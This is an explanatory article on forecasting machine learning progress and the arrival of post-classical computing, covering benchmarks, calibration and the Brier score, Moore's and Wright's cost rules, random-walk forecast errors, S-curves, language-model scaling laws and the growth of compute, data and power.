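# Forecasting Machine Learning Progress and the Uncertain Arrival of Post-Classical Computing

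## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting machine learning means predicting how fast computer systems that learn from data will improve, what they will be able to do, and when. Officials use these forecasts to plan policy, investors to decide where to invest, and laboratories to set their research agendas. Most forecasters either extend a measured trend or collect the judgement of specialists. Both methods rely on a record of past progress that comes almost entirely from one kind of machine, the digital silicon chip. A related but much less settled question is when another kind of machine, such as a quantum or optical computer, might take over a large part of the chip's work.

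### Machine learning, compute and benchmarks

A machine learning system derives its own rule from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. Deep learning, the form behind today's leading systems, passes data through many layers of simple units that loosely resemble neurons and are joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. In training, the system produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, different layers detect different features of the data, which nobody has specified by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, in which early layers come to detect edges and later ones combine edges into faces or objects.

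The amount of calculation all this takes is called compute. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have lately also used more compute after training, by having a model write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. Training compute alone now explains less of how well a system performs, which makes forecasting harder.

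Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems. MMLU, a widely used one, covers 57 subjects from law to chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. After that, the leading models' scores clustered near the top, and MMLU could no longer distinguish them well. Benchmarks give forecasters data to plot, but they are an imperfect measure of usefulness because systems often do better on tests than in the messier conditions of real work.

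### Classical and post-classical computing

Classical computing works with definite bits, each either 0 or 1, today almost always on digital silicon chips. Post-classical computing is a loose name for a possible era in which other machines do much of that work. Four candidates come up most often:

- Quantum computers hold information in quantum states and use interference between those states to solve certain problems in far fewer steps.
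- Neuromorphic machines copy features of the brain's wiring, and their units communicate in short electrical spikes.
- Optical (or photonic) machines compute with light, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of deep learning.
- Analog machines represent numbers by continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of digits.

"Post-classical computing" has no settled definition, and organisations that survey the field use their own labels. *Unconventional Computing*, an outlook from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, groups neuromorphic and optical machines with computing that uses living cells or lab-grown brain tissue, but treats quantum computing separately. *Beyond Silicon*, a web page from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, groups quantum computing with photonic, neuromorphic and biological computing.

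The categories also overlap. BrainScaleS is both analog and neuromorphic, and some quantum computers are optical. Intel's Loihi 2 chips are neuromorphic in design but also digital and made of silicon, so a world that ran on them would be post-classical under one definition and classical under another. A forecast of "the arrival of post-classical computing" can't be proved wrong unless it specifies which definition it uses.

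### Three kinds of question

Some forecasts are about a measured quantity, such as how much compute the largest training run of 2029 will use. Past values of the quantity exist, and people will keep measuring it. The forecast is a number, so it can be nearly right.

Other forecasts concern when a capability will arrive, and much of the difficulty is in defining that capability. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition ties the milestone to economic value, but no company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer from indirect signs whether the milestone had been reached.

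Arrival can also mean several different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it spreads into ordinary products, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after adoption. So one forecaster could expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, another could expect no major effect on jobs before 2045, and both could be right.

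The hardest forecasts are those in which one computing paradigm (a physical basis and way of organising computation that many successive products share) replaces another. GESDA predicts in its 25-year outlooks that optical computing will become general-purpose and replace conventional hardware in "several important tasks and applications", and that the technological basis of AI will shift to neuromorphic machines. These forecasts leave open which tasks and how large a shift. No standard series tracks the share of the world's useful computation that runs on each kind of machine, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate and no obvious number to check in 25 years. A replacement forecast also has to account for improvements in silicon over the same period.

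### Extending a trend, or asking people

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. If that continued for three more years, the largest training runs would use between 64 and 216 times as much compute as today's. The range is this wide because the modest difference between the two rates compounds every year. The method also assumes that the causes of past growth will continue, so it cannot predict when a shortage of money, electricity or data will slow that growth.

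Expert elicitation means asking specialists for dates or probabilities and combining their answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. Experts can consider things that aren't in any data series, such as a promising unpublished method or a known dead end. They can also make the same mistakes as each other, and knowing how a technology works is a different skill from putting probabilities on its future.

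The two methods overlap in practice. Anyone extrapolating a trend has to judge which measurements to include and how long the trend will continue, and most experts have looked at the trends before they give a forecast.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a defined event, a date and a probability, as in "An AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025, with probability 0.7." "Human-level AI is coming soon" has none of these, so no outcome can prove it wrong. The event needs enough detail that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. For a test score, that means specifying which version of the test is used, who runs it and whether the system may search the web.

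The writer of a precise forecasting question must replace what people care about, such as general intelligence, with something a judge can verify. This substitute is usually easier to achieve, and readers can mistake a forecast of it for a forecast of the broader goal. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these easier substitutes make dates on public forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

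Forecasts of dates can also mislead, because the same forecast can be summarized by different dates. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the remaining 50% over later years and "never". The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, although there is an 82% chance that the milestone does not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. There is no average date, because the forecast includes some chance of "never", which has no date.

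This confusion has affected news coverage of AI forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for that acceleration had already moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a large delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these are different statistics. The newspapers had used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ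 from the median of many simulated runs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

### Forecasts and scenarios

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a connected account of one way events could go. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group wrote it because it knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Working through the consequences step by step exposes gaps that a date alone would hide, but each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all ten occur is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers nevertheless tend to find a story more convincing when it has more detail.

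A scenario can therefore be useful without being probable. Military planners prepare for contingencies they think unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way, to structure a range of futures worth preparing for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Scenarios are harder to hold to account than forecasts. These four have no probabilities, so they cannot be scored, although readers can still check individual dated claims within them.

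### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of many events, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single forecast.

The usual way to score probabilities comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system instead of saying what they believed, and proposed a rule that removes the temptation. In its common modern form, the Brier score of one forecast is

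(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions; 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 0.5 every time earns exactly 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles these figures.)

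The squaring is what makes honesty pay. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 if they state 0.8 and 0.20 if they state 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

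The score also rewards forecasts that distinguish occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't, which calibration does not measure. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, and it would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored just under 0.10.

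Scores do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones on rare events, and the replacement of a computing paradigm within any given year is presumably a rare event. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, their estimates differ tenfold, yet both score almost exactly zero if nothing happens. It takes a very large number of such questions to distinguish the two forecasters.

### Why one miss says little

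A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail one time in five. Suppose a rival said 60%. The rival gave this outcome twice the probability (0.4 against 0.2), so the failure shifts the odds between the two forecasters by a factor of two in the rival's favor, which is weak evidence. If the first forecaster had said 99%, the factor would be forty.

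Even a run of results gives limited evidence about a forecaster's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 80% on each of twenty independent questions, between 13 and 19 of the events will happen in about 95% of cases. Thirteen is also the expected count if the true rate is only 65%. Forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because one general slowdown would make many of them wrong together, so twenty questions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

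Forecasts of a measured quantity build up a record fairly quickly, since a new value arrives every year or every few months, but arrival and replacement forecasts do not. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival date has come true yet, so nobody has a tested record on that question, and that a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it. They recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce scores within a few years. Without such milestones, a 25-year forecast made in 2026 about optical chips would be scored only once, in 2051.

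## How a technology trend is extended into the future

Many technologies improve at a roughly steady percentage rate, so forecasters usually plot the logarithm of price or performance over time. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiples, so steady percentage change appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. For example, if a device's price falls from $1,000 to $500 in two years and to $250 in the next two, the second fall is half as large in dollars, but both are 50% cuts and cover the same distance on the logarithmic scale.

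### From a slope to a doubling time

If a quantity y grows exponentially, its natural logarithm follows

ln y = a + bt

where t is time in years and b is the slope of the line. Doubling y always adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to ln y. The line rises by b each year, so it takes 0.693/b years to rise by that much, and this is the doubling time. For falling costs the same sum gives the time in which the cost halves.

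*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) lists the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost for 66 technologies. For transistors, the logarithm fell by 0.50 a year on average, so the cost halved about every 1.4 years. For solar modules it fell by 0.10 a year, so the cost halved about every seven years.

### Moore's rule and Wright's rule

Forecasters commonly use one of two formulas for the cost of a unit of some technology. Moore's rule generalises Gordon Moore's forecast about the number of transistors on a chip, and it makes cost fall exponentially with time:

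cost = A·e^(−bt)

Wright's rule comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It makes cost fall as a power of x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production, x, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 1/3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%.

The two rules have different implications for policy. Under Moore's rule, the cost depends only on the date. Wright's rule is usually taken to mean that people learn by making things, in which case a government could lower the cost sooner by buying more. That works only if production causes the fall in cost, and some of the causation may run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

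In practice the two rules are hard to tell apart. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, then t equals ln x divided by g, plus a constant, and substituting this into Moore's rule gives a cost proportional to x^(−b/g), which is Wright's rule with w = b/g. If production grows at 0.3 a year and cost falls at 0.1 a year, for example, both rules fit the data perfectly.

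### Testing the rules on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few others such as beer. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. The paper tested the rules by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. It measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, so a miss by a factor of two counted the same however much the technology cost.

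Wright's rule forecast best, and Moore's rule was close behind. A rule based only on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Moore's rule and a rule that combined annual with cumulative production did somewhat worse over long ones. The researchers dropped a sixth rule, which combined time with cumulative production, because it fitted the past well but produced large and erratic forecast errors. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a formula has enough adjustable parts to match chance variation in the data.

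Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Moore's and Wright's rules nearly tied because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's argument applied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products and technologies. They also showed that Wright's rule can gain a clear advantage only where production growth fluctuates a lot, which it seldom did.

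Wright's narrow lead probably matters even less in a real forecast. In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues predicted unit cost from cumulative production, using the production figures that later occurred. A real forecaster has to predict production as well. Moore's rule is simpler and about as accurate for forecasting what a technology will cost in 2035 if nothing unusual happens.

### Cost as a random walk

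A line on a logarithmic plot gives a single number for each future year, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond worked out the likely error by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation s. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the price of solar modules by 20% this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price. The older method fits a fixed line through all the data and assumes that the price will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

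To forecast T years ahead, they take the latest value and add T times the estimated drift. The estimate, μ̂, is the average yearly change over the last m years. The error of the forecast is therefore

error = T(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T)

The second part is the sum of T future shocks. If the shocks are independent and each has variance s², their sum has variance s²T. The first part comes from getting the drift wrong. An average over m years has variance s²/m, and multiplying the average by T multiplies its variance by T². Past shocks and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add:

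variance of the error = s²(T + T²/m)

The T term comes from future shocks, which nobody can foresee, so it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The T²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift and shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when T equals m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, error in the drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

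For a technology with s = 0.2, meaning that a typical year departs from the trend by about 20%, and ten years of data, the standard deviation of the error in a forecast T years ahead is 0.2 × √(T + T²/10). Raising e to that power gives a factor by which the forecast might be too high or too low.

| Years ahead (T) | Future shocks (T) | Error in the slope (T²/m) | One standard deviation, as a factor |
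|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 4.7 |

If the trend is for costs to halve every three and a half years, the central forecast for 20 years ahead is a cost about 55 times lower than today's. One standard deviation is a factor of 4.7 in either direction, which gives a range from about 12 times lower to nearly 260 times lower. The actual cost should fall outside that range about a third of the time. With 40 years of data, the factor would drop to 3.0, and it would still be 2.4 if the slope were known perfectly.

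The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same short record, which adds some uncertainty. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error (relative to the estimated noise) by (m − 1)/(m − 3). They also use Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than the normal curve does.

### Correlated shocks, and how the formula performed

Yearly shocks turned out not to be independent. A year in which costs fell unusually fast tended to precede another such year, so shocks accumulated instead of cancelling. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

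y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the fraction that carries over. With θ = 0 the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. A value of 0.63 matched the real errors well. In the worked example above, this correction raises the factor at 5 years from 1.7 to 2.0, and the factor at 20 years from 4.7 to 8.0.

The test data came mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Of the 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data, and checked the results against simulated technologies that followed the model exactly. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicted. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to the longest records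 they could test widely, so older data remained useful.

The fit is a little less impressive than this suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to reproduce the observed errors. The overall size of the errors was therefore bound to match, although a single value did have to work for 20 different horizons. The average of the θ values estimated for individual technologies was only 0.25. Such short records give poor estimates of θ, but the higher value may also reflect other sources of error, such as changes in the underlying drift. Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to select technologies. They removed nuclear electricity, crude oil and 11 others because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster partway through could not have known.

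A trend forecast is easier to get right over a short period. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's rule to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. This forecast extended 44 years of data by only four years, so an error in the slope would have had little effect.

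### When one technology overtakes another

The same method gives the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another, which is closer to the question of when a new kind of computer might replace an old one. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules, whose costs fell by about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival that started at a third of the cost and did not improve. The expected gap closes after ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, when the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50%. Noise in the two costs affects how quickly the probability rises around that date, but not the date itself.

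This calculation requires a cost history for both technologies in the same unit, which is difficult to get even for electricity. The price of a solar module leaves out installation and storage, and Farmer and Lafond lacked consistent records for the other parts of a solar installation, so they did not forecast when solar power would become cheaper than coal or nuclear power. New computing hardware often has no such cost history.

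### What the formula assumes

Like any extrapolation, the formula assumes that the past process will continue, with the same drift and the same amount of noise. It allows for noise and for error in the estimated drift, but it gives no probability to a change in the drift itself. Such a change occurred in the cost of building coal-fired power plants, which fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. A forecast made in 1975 from excellent data would have predicted further declines, with a narrow error range.

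Farmer and Lafond acknowledge such breaks, and their data contain several. They argue that the breaks were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless, which is fair for the technologies they studied. But those technologies had all lasted long enough to leave a price record, and most had kept improving. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence about a technology that is approaching a physical limit or has not yet reached the market.

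### Choosing a curve

Everything so far assumes that the line on the logarithmic plot is straight. Growth can also slow down as it approaches a ceiling, which produces an S-shaped curve, or it can speed up so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, or inflection, when y reaches half of L. Long before t₀ the curve is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The logistic equals that exponential multiplied by (1 − y/L), so at 5% of the ceiling the two differ by only 5%. Ordinary noise is larger than that. The data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling until the quantity is well on the way to it, and by then there is not much time left. An S-curve at 5% of its ceiling reaches the midpoint after a little over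 four more of its early doubling times, when the exponential is already twice as high. After another four it has almost stopped, and the exponential is 20 times too high.

The table below compares three curves that have the same level and growth rate today, with a doubling time of about two years. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20, and the accelerating curve's growth rate rises by about 3% a year.

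| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years ago | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 3 years ago | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In 5 years | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| In 15 years | 19 | 191 | 758 |

Over the past six years the three curves are never more than about 30% apart, so a few noisy measurements could not distinguish between them. Fifteen years from now, the highest is about 40 times the lowest. The error formula for the random walk does not account for this divergence because it assumes the trend is a straight line.

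Epidemiologists have the same problem, since infections also grow exponentially at first and then level off. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to the COVID-19 outbreak in Spain and found that they could not tell when the peak would come, even after a visible slowdown in new cases. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities of different outcomes.

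Longer records don't necessarily show which curve to extend. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times had shortened in all six, so the paper could reject exponential growth at a constant rate. But several other curves fitted about equally well: two exponentials joined at a break, an exponential whose rate grows exponentially, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. These curves lay close together over more than a century of data but diverged widely when extended. The hyperbola must eventually stop fitting, since no computer can be infinitely fast, but that limit doesn't determine when.

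Forecasters of AI are now having this argument about a much shorter record. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, and this length has risen roughly exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures up to November 2025 and put the inflection point in June 2025. Their curve had a far smaller squared error in task length than METR's exponential, but they admit that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of task length. The choice makes a large difference because the few most recent systems, with the longest tasks, dominate the fit in raw units, while a system from 2019 counts as much as one from 2025 on a logarithmic scale.

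METR's later results kept rising. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a series that ran to May 2026 and did not dispute that the growth was exponential, which counts against an inflection in June 2025. The new data cannot yet test a second model that Ge and colleagues proposed, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the more recent technique of training them to reason. In this model, a series of S-curves can look like one exponential for as long as new techniques keep arriving, but the curve can't be used to predict whether they will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly presents four models that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

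The shape of a trend also depends on what the vertical axis measures. A dollar or a transistor is a fairly natural unit, but task length is a proxy for difficulty, which does not rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are the same tenfold step on METR's logarithmic plot. A straight line on that plot means that task length is growing at a constant rate, but the same data might form a curve if the axis measured difficulty.

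## Predicting the results of larger training runs

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, follows a far more regular trend than task length. It falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models and more data. OpenAI once extrapolated such a curve across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was almost exactly right. Predicting what a model will be able to do from its loss is much harder.

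A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is one half and 2.3 if p is one tenth. Researchers average this over a large amount of text, usually held out of the training data so that memorising doesn't help. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model with an average loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of 10, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

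### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is not perfectly predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimates E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, based on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind.

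Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute. The table shows two such steps. Its last column uses different constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI obtained in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by reading the data off a published chart and repeating the fit.

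| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss | Loss with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.034 | 0.078 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

With the original constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, which halves the part above E from 0.44 to 0.22. The next hundredfold increase halves that part again, so returns diminish steadily.

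The two sets of constants agree on the smallest model in the table, which is within the range of the experiments. They differ by 0.08 on the largest, mainly because the refit put E at 1.82. That difference is large, given that the original formula puts the largest model's loss only 0.11 above the floor. As with the S-curves in the previous section, it is hard to estimate where the curve levels off using data far from that point.

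### How to divide the compute

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), from OpenAI, found that loss follows smooth power laws. It concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times, and their estimates imply roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

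DeepMind tested the new advice with Chinchilla, a model that had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier Gopher model and was trained on over four times as much data, using about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights and normally declines over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, so the short runs looked worse than they should have. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) showed that this was not the main cause. It reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the gap without careful decay of the learning rate, by counting the computation in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up period for small models and tuning the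 optimizer separately for each size.

The 2020 curves fitted well over many orders of magnitude but led to bad recommendations, because part of the slope came from how the team had trained its small models. A scaling law reflects the training recipe as well as the relationship between size and loss.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

The most impressive forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same method that it planned to use for GPT-4 and fitted

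L = aC^b + c

where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss. The formula needs only one input because the recipe already fixed how to split compute between parameters and data. The largest of the small models used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

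Nobody outside OpenAI could check the prediction of GPT-4's loss, since the GPT-4 Technical Report omits the model's size, data and compute and shows the result only as a chart. It is also a single success, and a company has less reason to publish a failed prediction. Still, it is good evidence that loss is predictable when only scale changes.

### Forecasting the inputs

OpenAI knew how large the GPT-4 run would be, but someone forecasting the models of 2029 has to predict the size of the training runs and how much better training methods will be by then. Most of the standard estimates come from Epoch AI. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) measured the growth of training compute, Ho and colleagues (2024) measured improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and Cottier and colleagues (2024) measured the rising cost of training. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text exists, and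 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projected power demand in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025).

| Input | Growth per year | Range or projection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4 to 5 times | 4 to 5 times | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times | Ho and colleagues |
| Text in training datasets | 3.7 times | 100 to 1,000 trillion usable public tokens in total | Epoch AI; Villalobos and colleagues |
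| Cost of the largest runs | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 times | Cottier and colleagues |
| Electric power for the largest runs | About 2 times | 4 to 16 gigawatts for one run in 2030 | Epoch AI and EPRI |

Multiplying all these rates together would count some growth more than once, because developers use money and electricity to get compute. Compute has grown faster than either because chips do more calculation per dollar and per watt each year, and because training runs have become longer. A later section covers how long chips can keep improving.

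A shortage of any of these inputs could limit the use of the others. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text or generate more with a model, but the scaling law treats every token as new. A training run drawing 4 gigawatts would need the output of about four large nuclear reactors.

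Algorithmic efficiency means reaching the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (range: five to fourteen months). Forecasters often multiply this gain by the growth in physical compute to get "effective compute". Over three years, effective compute grows almost 400-fold if both rates are at the low end of the table and about 18,000-fold if both are at the high end. Nearly all of that spread comes from the uncertainty in algorithmic efficiency.

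The efficiency estimate also depends on the scale of the training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments and a literature search explained less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one method saves 10% of the compute on a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale, which would keep the distortion in their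 own figures small.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives at least 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, over ten times the level McCandlish cited. The compute trend tracks the largest runs at any company, so this doesn't refute it. But a forecaster who assumed that a leading model needs a run as large as the trend predicts would have been wrong about Anthropic. The company attributes the difference to better algorithms, and no outsider has published a check of its figures.

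### OpenAI's perplexity series

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 and written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. These values are not comparable with those in the scaling-law table because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.

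GPT-3.5 had a base loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss barely fell over the next two years or more: o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, had a base loss of 0.902. Then the loss fell quickly. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

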